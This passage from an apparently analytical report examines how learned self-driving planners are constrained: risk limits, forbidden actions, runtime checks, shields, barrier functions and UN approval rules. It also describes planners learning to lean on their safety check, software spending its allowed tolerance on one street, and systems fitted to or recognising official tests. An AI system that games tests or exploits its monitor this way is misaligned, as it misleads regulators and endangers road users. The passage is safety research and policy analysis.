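Another approach is to limit the worst cases, whoever they involve. A measure called conditional value at risk averages the risk over only the most dangerous share of trips, say the worst tenth. In the example this gives 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 would reject the policy. But if only 1% of trips were dangerous, with a risk of 0.3 each, the average over the worst tenth would be 0.03 and the policy would pass, although it is more dangerous for the people it endangers. Applying the limit to the worst hundredth would reject it. However, that average uses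 only 100 of every 10,000 trips, so measuring it accurately takes far more driving than measuring the mean over all trips.

### Priorities and forbidden actions

Developers can also train the software to put low risk strictly ahead of reward. The software learns separate estimates of each action's future risk and future reward. In each situation, it discards the actions whose estimated risk is noticeably above the lowest available, then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

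"Noticeably" needs a numerical threshold because learned estimates are noisy. Without a tolerance, the software would choose between actions based on meaningless differences in the ninth decimal place and would hardly ever consider travel time. But if it has a tolerance, it may use the full allowance at every decision. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a tolerance of one in a billion per decision could add up to a large risk, 36 in a million, over an hour of driving.

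Removing forbidden actions is simpler. Mbrice and colleagues removed braking and accelerating because their situations begin when braking can no longer help. They subtracted a billion from the software's internal score for each of these actions, which made the chance of choosing one practically zero. Unlike a Lagrangian limit, the removal holds from the first round of training.

Removing prohibited actions works best when those actions are wrong in every situation, and few driving actions are. Continuing at 50 km/h is fine on an empty road but lethal at an occupied crossing, so the software has to recognise the crossing before it can remove the action. By then the car may be too close to stop. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) makes this objection to "ethical governors", which permit or prohibit each action as it comes up, and calls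 them myopic. A runtime check that considers only the next action has the same weakness. A prohibition can also cause harm if the software applies it literally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* describes a hypothetical car that must never harm a human and therefore refuses to brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash.

### Ruling out whole policies

Svegliato and colleagues' method evaluates complete policies instead of single actions. One part of the system describes the task, such as reaching the office quickly. Another part contains a moral principle that classifies every possible policy as acceptable or unacceptable. The system then looks for the best acceptable policy. Because it considers the whole journey in advance, it can avoid a road on which it would later have to choose between two bad actions.

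Researchers tested three principles in a simulated city, where the car chooses its route and drives each road 10 mph below, at, or 10 mph above the speed limit. The strictest principle forbids any policy that has any chance of entering a listed state. The second adds up penalties for neglected duties, such as driving carefully near pedestrians, and requires the expected total to stay within a tolerance. This is equivalent to a constrained Markov decision process. The third allows only actions that a good driver has demonstrated.

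A car in traffic usually cannot reduce the probability of a forbidden outcome to zero, as the arguments about absolute limits and risk showed. Svegliato and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding states that the car controls, namely driving above the speed limit and driving at the limit where there are many pedestrians. The car can always comply because it detects how busy a road is before it chooses its speed.

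They also measured what each principle costs, which they call the price of morality. It is the largest loss in value, from any starting point, compared with a car that follows no principle. Value here depends on journey time, so the figures are roughly the extra time needed:

| Principle | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and slow down near many pedestrians | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
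| Stay within a penalty tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Imitate careful drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

Much of this extra journey time comes from the choice of comparison, since the car without principles speeds wherever it can. Obeying the speed limit accounts for over two thirds of the time added by the second principle. Publishing the added time is still helpful. Voters might accept journeys that take a fifth longer but reject journeys that take nearly twice as long, and they can't make that decision if the delay is hidden in a reward function.

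The tolerance produced a small version of the district problem. In the journey Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car used its allowance on the first street, where it sometimes broke the speed limit and did not slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic. It drove properly on the rest of the route. Residents of that street would have reason to object to a principle that the policy officially satisfies.

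In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts programmed the same moral requirements in two ways. When they used the separate moral principle, every resulting policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they adjusted the reward instead, most of the policies either were too slow or broke the rules, and the work took an average of 45 minutes instead of 24. The choice of requirements favoured the new method, because they included "at most once in expectation", which its second principle expresses directly. But regulators often write limits in that form, and the experts' trouble with rewards is believable, because small changes to a reward can have large effects on behaviour, which even specialists find hard to predict.

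In a follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, the same team of Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein asks whose interests such a principle covers. Their example is a car merging into another lane, and for simplicity they count only other motorists. They point out that a duty to stay in lane protects people in vehicles but may not reflect what cyclists, pedestrians or road workers need. A developer who has to list everybody affected is less likely to forget a group, but the calculations take longer as the list grows, in some cases exponentially longer.

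One of Nashed and colleagues' principles is based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. In their version, the car's prospects may not differ by more than a set amount from those of anyone else in a comparable situation. A car could comply by making everyone equally badly off, which is also a flaw in requiring equal miss rates for detectors.

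### A cost limit in recorded traffic

Svegliato and colleagues could guarantee their results because their city has a short list of states with known probabilities. Nobody can write such a list for real traffic, so developers have to use neural networks and accept weaker guarantees. Li and Okhrin applied the Lagrangian method in this more realistic setting.

They built a simulation from traffic that Waymo had recorded in six American cities, trained their planner on 1,300 scenes and tested it on 75 others. The planner earns reward for speed, progress and smoothness. It loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. These penalties alone would protect pedestrians poorly, so the researchers also measure risk separately from the reward, using the same mixture of average risk, inequality and worst injury as Geisslinger and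 colleagues' planner. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car itself.

Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the cost was close to zero most of the time, and a network learns little from thousands of zeros. Li and Okhrin's answer was to replay some moments more often than others during training, giving preference to those where the network's predictions of reward or cost had been most wrong. They trained the planner with three cost limits and measured the average risk to other road users in the test scenes:

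| Version of the planner | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Risk cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Cost limit, without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Cost limit with replay, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Cost limit with replay, everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

The first two versions have no limit, so their figures repeat. With the full method, tightening the limit steadily reduced the risk to others, to less than a fifth of the figure for the planner with no risk cost. In one scene, a cyclist was on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The full version stayed behind the cyclist, while the versions missing part of the method tried to overtake.

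The third row suggests that the cost limit accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the extra replay, a cost limit did about as well as an ordinary penalty, and the large improvement came when the network trained more often on the moments it had misjudged. During training with a limit of 1.0, only the full version settled below the limit. The others kept exceeding it, so including a constraint in training did not ensure that the finished planner would obey it.

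Li and Okhrin also point out that considering everyone's risk made the car itself safer. At the tightest limit, the car's own risk was 0.029, against 0.041 for the selfish version. The benefit was not consistent, since the selfish car was slightly safer at the loosest limit (0.025 against 0.031). The selfish version also reduced the risk to others, probably because a crash between two cars endangers both. Hitting a pedestrian does little damage to a car, so pedestrians can't count on the same protection. The results don't separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles, so they don't show how much the most vulnerable road users benefited.

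The limits are also hard to interpret. A limit of 0.6 applies to a weighted mixture of risk, inequality and severity added up over a scene, and nobody could translate it into injuries per million kilometres. A legislature could hardly debate whether to set the limit at 0.6 or 0.75, though it could debate a cap on injuries.

### What simulation cannot show

Li and Okhrin's planner received accurate information about nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so their test did not cover cases in which a real car detects someone late or not at all. Like Geisslinger and colleagues, they also measured success with the kind of risk estimate that the planner had learned to reduce. A danger that this estimate understates, such as a cyclist falling after a close pass, would not show up in the results.

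Seventy-five scenes are far too few to establish a crash rate. Even if they were a random sample and a planner got through all of them without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3.9% of such scenes at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's fleet gives more than half a million rides a week, so a sample this small would almost certainly miss the dangers that matter most to it.

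The other experiments were less like real driving. Mbrice and colleagues' software answered questions about lists of numbers and did not drive, even in simulation. Svegliato and colleagues' car chose routes and speeds but did not have to steer around anybody.

None of the three teams tested whether a finished system still meets its limit after developers retrain it on new data, as happens in every fleet that receives regular updates. Developers can use the same limit *d* in the next round of training, but the resulting network will be different, and only new measurements can show whether it still meets the limit.

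## Checks that overrule the learned driver on the road

Because retraining can undo what earlier training achieved, many developers use a runtime check to accept, alter or replace each path the learned planner proposes. The check can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to detect unacceptable paths and have a safer alternative ready. Engineers can test the check separately and leave it unchanged when they retrain the planner.

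*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a car of this kind that Toyota's self-driving division drove in downtown San Francisco. A network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposes a path. Hand-written rules then test whether the car could physically follow it, whether it breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light, and whether it comes too close to where other road users will probably be. If the path fails, the software generates some simple alternatives, including an emergency stop. The car follows the alternative most similar to the rejected path among those that pass the tests.

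The team compared the planner with and without the check in simulation:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human driver had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, whereas adding training data had reduced them only slowly. But the simulation was built from what the perception software had recorded, so a pedestrian the software missed would probably not have appeared in it. On a real street, both the planner and the check would have missed that pedestrian because they used the same perception software.

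### Shields and stored emergency stops

Vitelli and colleagues' rules check a few seconds of one path. A shield, which engineers compute in advance from a formal rule, can cover a longer period. They start with a simplified model that lists the possible states of the traffic and what each action could lead to. They mark every state that breaks the rule, such as a collision. Then they mark every state in which all the car's actions could lead to a marked state, depending on what others do, and repeat this step until no more states qualify. On the road, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. If a car needs 10 metres to stop and is 9 metres from an occupied crossing, it is in a marked state even though it has not hit anybody yet. Marking such states in advance answers the complaint that checks on single actions are short-sighted, at least for situations the model covers.

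Real sensors also provide data slightly late. At 10 metres per second, a quarter-second delay puts the car 2.5 metres ahead of where its data place it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, develops shields that allow for such delays and tests them in the CARLA driving simulator. It presents this as the first use of shields for collision avoidance in a realistic driving simulator, so the technique is still far from proven on roads. The thesis also tries a probabilistic shield for automated parking. This kind of shield blocks an action only when its chance of breaking the rule is too high, so somebody again has to choose a threshold.

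According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), reachability analysis computes every state that a system could reach within a certain time. It does not need a complete list of states beforehand. The check rejects a path if it would put the car anywhere another road user could be at that moment. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's path and can move at up to 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in the path after 1.5 seconds, so the car may continue if it will have passed by then, but not if it would arrive after 2 seconds.

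Over longer periods, this becomes absurdly cautious. After 5 seconds the same pedestrian could be anywhere within 10 metres, which covers most streets. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) identifies this spread as the main weakness of the method. One solution is to require only that the car could still stop in time, whatever the pedestrian does. The check can do this by always keeping a verified emergency stop in memory:

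1. The car follows a plan that ends in an emergency stop the check has already verified.
2. The planner proposes a new path.
3. The check takes the first fraction of a second of the new path and adds a new emergency stop to the end of it.
4. If this combination avoids everywhere that others could be, the car adopts it and stores the new stop. If not, the car keeps to the old plan and, unless a later proposal passes, carries out the old stop.

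The car will still have a verified way to stop, whatever the planner proposes. Lin and colleagues supervise their language model with a similar method, computing fail-safe manoeuvres that bring the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. However, their predictions cover only legal movements, so the guarantee may not cover a driver who runs a red light. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that several earlier designs assumed perfect sensors and surroundings that do not move.

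### A barrier at a crossing

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin is left, and the check limits how quickly the car may use it up. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) calls this limiting the "safety decay rate". Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from a crossing where somebody is standing, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. Let *h* be the distance left minus the stopping distance, so that

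*h* = 15 − 10 = 5 metres.

Without braking, the car gets 10 metres closer every second while its stopping distance stays the same, so *h* falls by 10 metres per second. Braking at a rate *a* also shortens the stopping distance, and *h* then falls by only 10 × (1 − *a*/5) metres per second. The check requires that *h* fall no faster than *h* itself per second, which at this moment means 5 metres per second:

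10 × (1 − *a*/5) ≤ 5, so *a* ≥ 2.5 m/s².

If the planner commands braking at 1 m/s², the check raises it to 2.5 m/s². A command to brake at 3 m/s² passes unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the rate at which it may shrink also falls, so *h* never reaches zero. The required braking peaks at about 3.9 m/s², which the car can achieve, and the car stays short of the crossing.

The developer decides how early the braking starts by setting how fast *h* may fall. If *h* could fall at twice its own value per second, the car would not have to brake yet, whereas at half its value per second it would have to brake at 3.75 m/s² immediately. All these settings keep the car off the crossing in theory, but a pedestrian would find the one that brakes latest much more frightening.

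The guarantee depends on facts that the formula takes for granted. In each of the last three rows below, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes as hard as it can:

| Situation | Distance to the person | Available braking | True *h* | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 15 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m | stops in time |
| Software detects the person late | 9 m | 5 m/s² | −1 m | 11 km/h |
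| Person steps out 6 m before the crossing | 9 m | 5 m/s² | −1 m | 11 km/h |
| Road is slippery | 15 m | 3 m/s² | −1.7 m | 11 km/h |

The slippery road is the most deceptive case. A check that still assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² would calculate that it can stop 5 metres short of the person. The check would at first require braking at only 2.5 m/s², and the car would hit the person at more than 11 km/h. The check therefore needs a cautious estimate of grip.

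A check must also have some response when *h* is already negative. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that moves among pedestrians with a barrier of this kind. If its perception software reports a new pedestrian too late for the robot to satisfy the constraint, the robot relaxes the constraint and adds a penalty for the shortfall. The robot therefore always receives a command, but the hard constraint becomes a penalty exactly when somebody is in danger. A car could instead have a fixed response, such as full braking in its lane.

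Real driving also departs from the formula because computers update commands at intervals. At ten updates a second, the car in the example travels a metre between updates. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies barriers to humanoid robots, with each command staying in force until the next update, and describes its filter as "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior". Carmakers would do well to describe their own checks as modestly.

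### Needless braking and dangerous stops

A check that brakes for people who are not there can cause crashes. Suppose a check prevents one serious crash every 100,000 hours and brakes needlessly once every 1,000 hours. It then brakes needlessly 100 times for each serious crash it prevents. If 1 in 200 of these stops causes a serious crash behind the car, the check loses half its benefit. If it instead brakes needlessly every 100 hours, it causes five serious crashes for each one it prevents.

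In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues therefore treat needless braking as a safety failure. Their illustrative target for driver assistance at high speed is one such failure every 10,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day could meet the target and still have about one case of needless braking a day across the whole fleet.

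Stopping can also be the wrong response to a real danger. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance or fire engine. A stored emergency stop protects people only if the car ends up somewhere safe, so the check must account for tunnels, junctions and following traffic. Each addition complicates a check that was meant to be simple enough to verify easily.

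Slowing down has drawbacks too, as the increase in passive driving in Vitelli and colleagues' test showed. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike could ride out at any moment. The safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. As with following distances, Mobileye wants regulators to define the "reasonable risk" a car may take. But Mobileye sells driving systems, so it has an interest in a definition that keeps its cars moving.

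### When the planner relies on the check

A planner trained with the check switched on may learn to depend on it. Suppose the planner approaches crossings at full speed and the check always brakes in time. The planner loses no reward for collisions, because none occur, and gains reward for arriving quickly, so training reinforces the fast approach. This leaves the check as the car's only protection, and its first failure at a crossing may be fatal.

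Developers can prevent this by penalising every proposal that the check has to correct. They can also test the planner with the check switched off. *CBF-RL* (2025) and *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) use barrier functions during training as well as afterwards, which could help if it teaches the planner to keep a safe distance on its own. Vitelli and colleagues avoided the problem by training their planner only to imitate human drivers. They judged it on the road partly by how often the fallback had to take over. A regulator could ask companies for this figure with every update.

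The figure matters because even an unchanged check can let more collisions through. In Vitelli and colleagues' simulation, the check failed to prevent about 1 in 20 collisions. If an update made the planner's proposals lead to twice as many collisions and the check still prevented 95% of them, the car would have about 9 collisions per 1,000 miles instead of 4.6.

### What developers use

Most of the large developers now describe some version of this design, though they differ in how much of the check is learned. Waymo calls its validation layer independent and "a hard backstop", but the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. In 2025 Waymo said that the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If the check relies on those signals, one bad update could affect both the path and the check. Waymo publishes crash figures for the whole car, which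 don't measure how much the check contributes.

Backup systems protect a car much better when their failures are independent. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe Mobileye's arrangement of a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. For example, the primary system estimates where the lane is, and the guardian judges whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's estimate. Suppose each component fails in 1 of every 1,000 situations, independently of the others. The car goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which happens in about 3 situations per million. But if a tenth of the failures affect all three at once, perhaps because low sun blinds the cameras they share, the car goes wrong in at least 100 situations per million.

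Mobileye tries to keep failures separate by running one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the source of the company's following-distance rule, contains principles that "don't need to be learned". Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company announced a layer for interpreting social situations, which it keeps separate from fast, safety-critical decisions.

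Mobileye aims for its driving decisions to cause no crashes. This is less ambitious than it sounds, because the company counts perception errors separately and makes worst-case assumptions only within agreed limits. If the car hits a child it detected too late, the crash is not counted against its driving decisions. Separating the two kinds of failure helps engineers find the fault, but the public needs to know the total number of crashes from both.

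NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, runs two complete systems in parallel. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows an end-to-end network beside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails then send either the network's validated plan or a fallback plan to the controls. In June 2026 NVIDIA described such guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", which are easier to inspect than Waymo's learned check.

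The Mercedes-Benz CLA already uses NVIDIA's paired design for driver assistance. Kani notes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the safety body Euro NCAP named the car the best performer of 2025. That rating also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, and a human driver supervises the system, so the rating doesn't measure the guardrails. A comparison with and without the check, like the one Vitelli and colleagues made, would be more useful, but none of these companies' documents reports one.

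### The case against a separate rule layer

Wayve, a British company, builds end-to-end networks. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that attempts to combine a learned system with rules often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. A car meets something new on every drive, and rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Kendall's example is a road worker who was unrolling a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but did not mean to step out. A rule to wait for anyone at a crossing could have kept the car there for minutes.

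A rule layer can also overrule a network that is right. If the check's perception software mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall, the check will brake the car hard in fast traffic, even if the network has learned to recognise steam. Kendall adds that cars can learn caution from training without a rule. Wayve's cars, for example, creep forward at blind turns until they can see, and slow down in fog.

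Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye reply that a network trained to predict human driving will reproduce common behaviour even when it is incorrect. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, so the network learns to do the same. Developers can correct this with rewards, but they then have to specify what counts as correct, which puts rules back into the training. Waymo bases its objection on its own tests, which it has not released. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Both Mobileye and Waymo compete with the firms they are criticising.

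Vitelli and colleagues' result is easier to inspect, but it is old. Their planner learned from 300 hours of driving, a tiny fraction of what Tesla's fleet now supplies every day. A modern network would propose far fewer plans that lead to collisions, so a check would prevent fewer crashes and its needless interventions would matter more.

In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an independent engineer, was impressed that a Wayve test car slowed early for a delivery van in a narrow old street and judged the gap well. But this was one supervised drive in dry weather, and Dickmann expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems to be about safety cases and European approval. Kendall partly agrees, saying that more data alone will not remove a network's errors and that the design itself must be safe. A 2026 funding announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve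 investor, likewise refers to a "safety-by-design architecture", but the phrase could mean anything from spare computers to a rule layer.

The argument for end-to-end learning is much stronger on how well a car drives than on what will stay the same after the next update. Topan and colleagues estimate that developers need evidence of no more than one fatal failure in every 10 to 100 million hours, which is more hours than any test fleet can drive. A company with a single network has to rebuild much of its statistical case for safety whenever the network changes. The proof behind a fixed check remains valid after an update as long as its assumptions about perception, other road users and grip still hold. A check that covers only a few serious dangers would also leave the network free to handle situations like that of the man and his carpet.

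### Why distance is easier to check than dignity

A runtime check works well when the car can detect a violation before it happens and still prevent it. Rules about distance to a cyclist meet both conditions, as do right-of-way rules at a junction if the map and the detected positions are correct. The check doesn't depend on why the planner chose the path.

Whether a car respects a person's dignity often depends on why it chose its path. Suppose one planner steers towards an older man because that path allows more braking, and another does so because it gives his life less weight on account of his age. A check that examines only paths can't tell the two apart. Reachability analysis can therefore establish whether the car might hit the man, but not whether his age influenced the choice. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) lists ethical verification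 by reachability analysis among its open questions.

Discrimination can also be impossible to see in any single journey. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a fleet is safer than human drivers overall but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Each path the cars took might have passed the check because its estimated risk was small.

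Most privacy violations come from what the company does with its footage, not from the planner's decisions. A separate component could still enforce the limits on keeping and sharing recordings, but it would belong in the company's data centre and would have to overrule the company's staff.

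## Approval, software updates and the limit on learning in the car

A company can rewrite a runtime check as easily as it can retrain the planner. For a limit to hold even when the company would rather drop it, someone outside the company has to know what each update changed and be able to refuse it. Regulators used to certify the brakes and lights of a finished vehicle and license its driver separately. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that updates alter its behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

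### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. The forum includes countries outside Europe, such as China, Japan and the United States. It approved two parallel texts, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because its members belong to two different treaties.

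According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling dangers throughout the product's life. It must demonstrate in a safety case that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor and report on their performance, and every car must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, add that manufacturers must report critical events promptly and submit performance data every year. Each car must also allow remote termination, which switches the driving system off until someone restores its authorisation.

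The rules set few pass marks. According to a session report filed with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". A British proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard.

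This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it could weaken a fixed limit. In a safety case, a developer argues that the remaining risk is reasonable, and could make that argument for a whole fleet even if one group bears most of the risk. To protect a limit, the developer has to state it in the safety case as a separate claim with its own evidence, for example that no formula for comparing paths uses an estimate of anyone's age as an input.

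Neither text yet binds manufacturers by itself. The vote established the technical regulation under a 1998 treaty that lets each country decide which parts to put into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that if a country cannot adopt the regulation, it gives the forum its reasons in writing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

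Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 treaty used mainly by countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It takes effect on the day of adoption, but does not bind countries that have objected or have announced that they will not apply it from that date. It was therefore still a draft in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

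### In-vehicle learning and the weighting of people

An approval means little if the car can change its own driving afterwards. Sandhu and colleagues, lawyers at a Canadian firm, list a "Prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the UN requirements. But under that heading they write that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time.

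A rule against learning in use would let an authority refuse approval simply because the car learns. If the rules only assume that the car doesn't learn in use, the manufacturer could argue that its car meets every listed requirement, and the authority would have to reply that the evidence doesn't apply to software that keeps changing.

The second reading seems more likely. *ADS* (2025), by the industry associations CLEPA and OICA, proposed clarifying a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" in the draft technical regulation. Drafters normally use a statement to explain something, not to impose a duty. An explicit ban would have been easy to write. FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring clubs, had put one to a UN meeting: "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed".

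The difference has little practical effect at the moment, because a car that changed its own driving software would bypass the required approval of new versions. When the UN working party discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), OICA, which represents carmakers, agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to the car's type approval. A clear ban would still be better, since a manufacturer with a profitable learning feature would have a strong reason to challenge in court the assumption that approval rules already prohibit it.

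A ban on learning in the car would have to define learning. A sensible one would let a car note the position of new roadworks and share it with the fleet, because this changes how other cars drive only by giving them a new fact. It would forbid a car from learning to leave cyclists less room, because that changes how the car responds to facts. Even new facts need some control, because a map update that relabelled a pavement as a driveway could switch off the protection for people standing on it.

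The UN texts may also lack a counterpart to the EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Neither law firm's summary mentions one, and neither does UN News, but this is only weak evidence because summaries leave things out. Under the clauses Sidley quotes, the car's driving must not cause a collision, and when one is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Read alone, the second clause could lead a planner to hit a sturdy 30-year-old instead of a frail 80-year-old, which the EU ban appears to rule out.

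If the technical regulation lacks a ban on learning in the car, countries that use it can add one, because the 1998 treaty lets governments keep stricter rules. The 1958 treaty is more of a problem. Sandhu and colleagues explain that its members recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could get a car approved in Japan and sell it in the EU without further approval. They also expect the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 soon. The European Commission should make sure that its own ban still applies to cars with a foreign approval.

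### One update, from retraining to release

Suppose passengers complain that a fleet's cars spend too long behind cyclists. The developer collects thousands of recordings of slow overtaking and retrains the planner on better versions of them. It then runs regression tests, which replay stored scenes to check that the new software has not become worse at anything the old software did well. In these made-up results, the cars leave the following average distances when they overtake:

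| Cyclists | Share of overtakings | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 1.70 m | 1.85 m |
| Older | 20% | 1.70 m | 1.60 m |
| All | 100% | 1.70 m | 1.80 m |

No car in the tests comes closer than 1.5 metres to a cyclist, the legal minimum in German towns, and the average distance has grown by 10 centimetres, so the update passes. But older cyclists now get 25 centimetres less room than younger ones. The developer would notice this difference only if the test records included each cyclist's age.

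The developer must then decide whether the update needs approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for software updates. For each update, the manufacturer records whether it affects anything covered by the car's approval. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. Because the manufacturer makes the first judgement, an engineer who saw this update as a small improvement in comfort might never send it to the authority. An authority that did receive it would probably look for a higher risk of crashes and find none.

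The company then sends the software to the cars. Monitoring picks up collisions and dangerous incidents, but overtaking at 1.6 metres is neither, so nobody reports it.

Even if monitoring revealed the problem, the manufacturer might not have to correct it. In May 2026, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which manufacturers would have to analyse every reported occurrence but not carry out every correction they identified. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the reasoning as an overall assessment of the consequences and the impact of a change. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, because a hurried fix can create a new danger, but for a non-negotiable limit it would let the manufacturer make the trade-off that the limit was supposed to prevent.

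The loss would have been easiest to catch during the regression tests. An authority could keep its own set of paired scenes, identical except for the cyclist's apparent age, and require every software version to pass tests on them, even if the developer considers the change minor. The tests can run overnight, so they need not delay an urgent repair.

In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" covering a company's data, model development and control of changes, partly to avoid approving each model update again. The proposal has merit because re-examining every version could delay a fix for a dangerous fault. But a company could pass an audit of its procedures and still release the update in the example. Authorities could let an audited company release an update without a new approval once the update has passed the fixed tests.

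GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the UN's drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" among topics for later work, and that final drafts of the next amendments would be due by January 2029 under the group's requested mandate.

### What a clean test can prove about "never"

Suppose testers put a new version through 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians, and it never breaks the limit. If the true chance of a violation is *p* per encounter, the chance of a clean result is

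(1 − *p*)^3000.

At *p* = 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean encounters is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of clean encounters gives nearly the same answer as the full formula.

A large fleet can have many violations at a rate that sounds low. Assume that a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, with ten such encounters on each:

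| Clean encounters in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Violations a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |

Those figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero, but no row in such a table can show that violations never happen. A single violation among the 3,000 would show that they do, and would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1 in 630.

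The encounters also have to be independent and typical of real traffic. If the car passes the same crossing 3,000 times at noon, that is little evidence of how it will behave on a wet evening elsewhere. Simulation makes 30 million encounters practical, but only with simulated pedestrians. Strictly, the count has to start again after each update.

A developer can also pass a test by fitting its system to known scenarios. The International Transport Forum warns of this and recommends that authorities keep changing the scenarios and choose some at random. The FIA wanted authorities to be able to detect "cycle beating", in which software recognises an official test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's did in diesel emissions tests.

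The same calculation works for paired tests of equal treatment. If testers run 3,000 independent pairs that differ only in the pedestrian's apparent age, and the car's path never differs by more than the permitted amount, they can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such pairs would fail. Some of the pairs should be emergencies in which the car cannot avoid hitting someone, because the EU ban applies to those cases and ordinary driving would produce hardly any of them.

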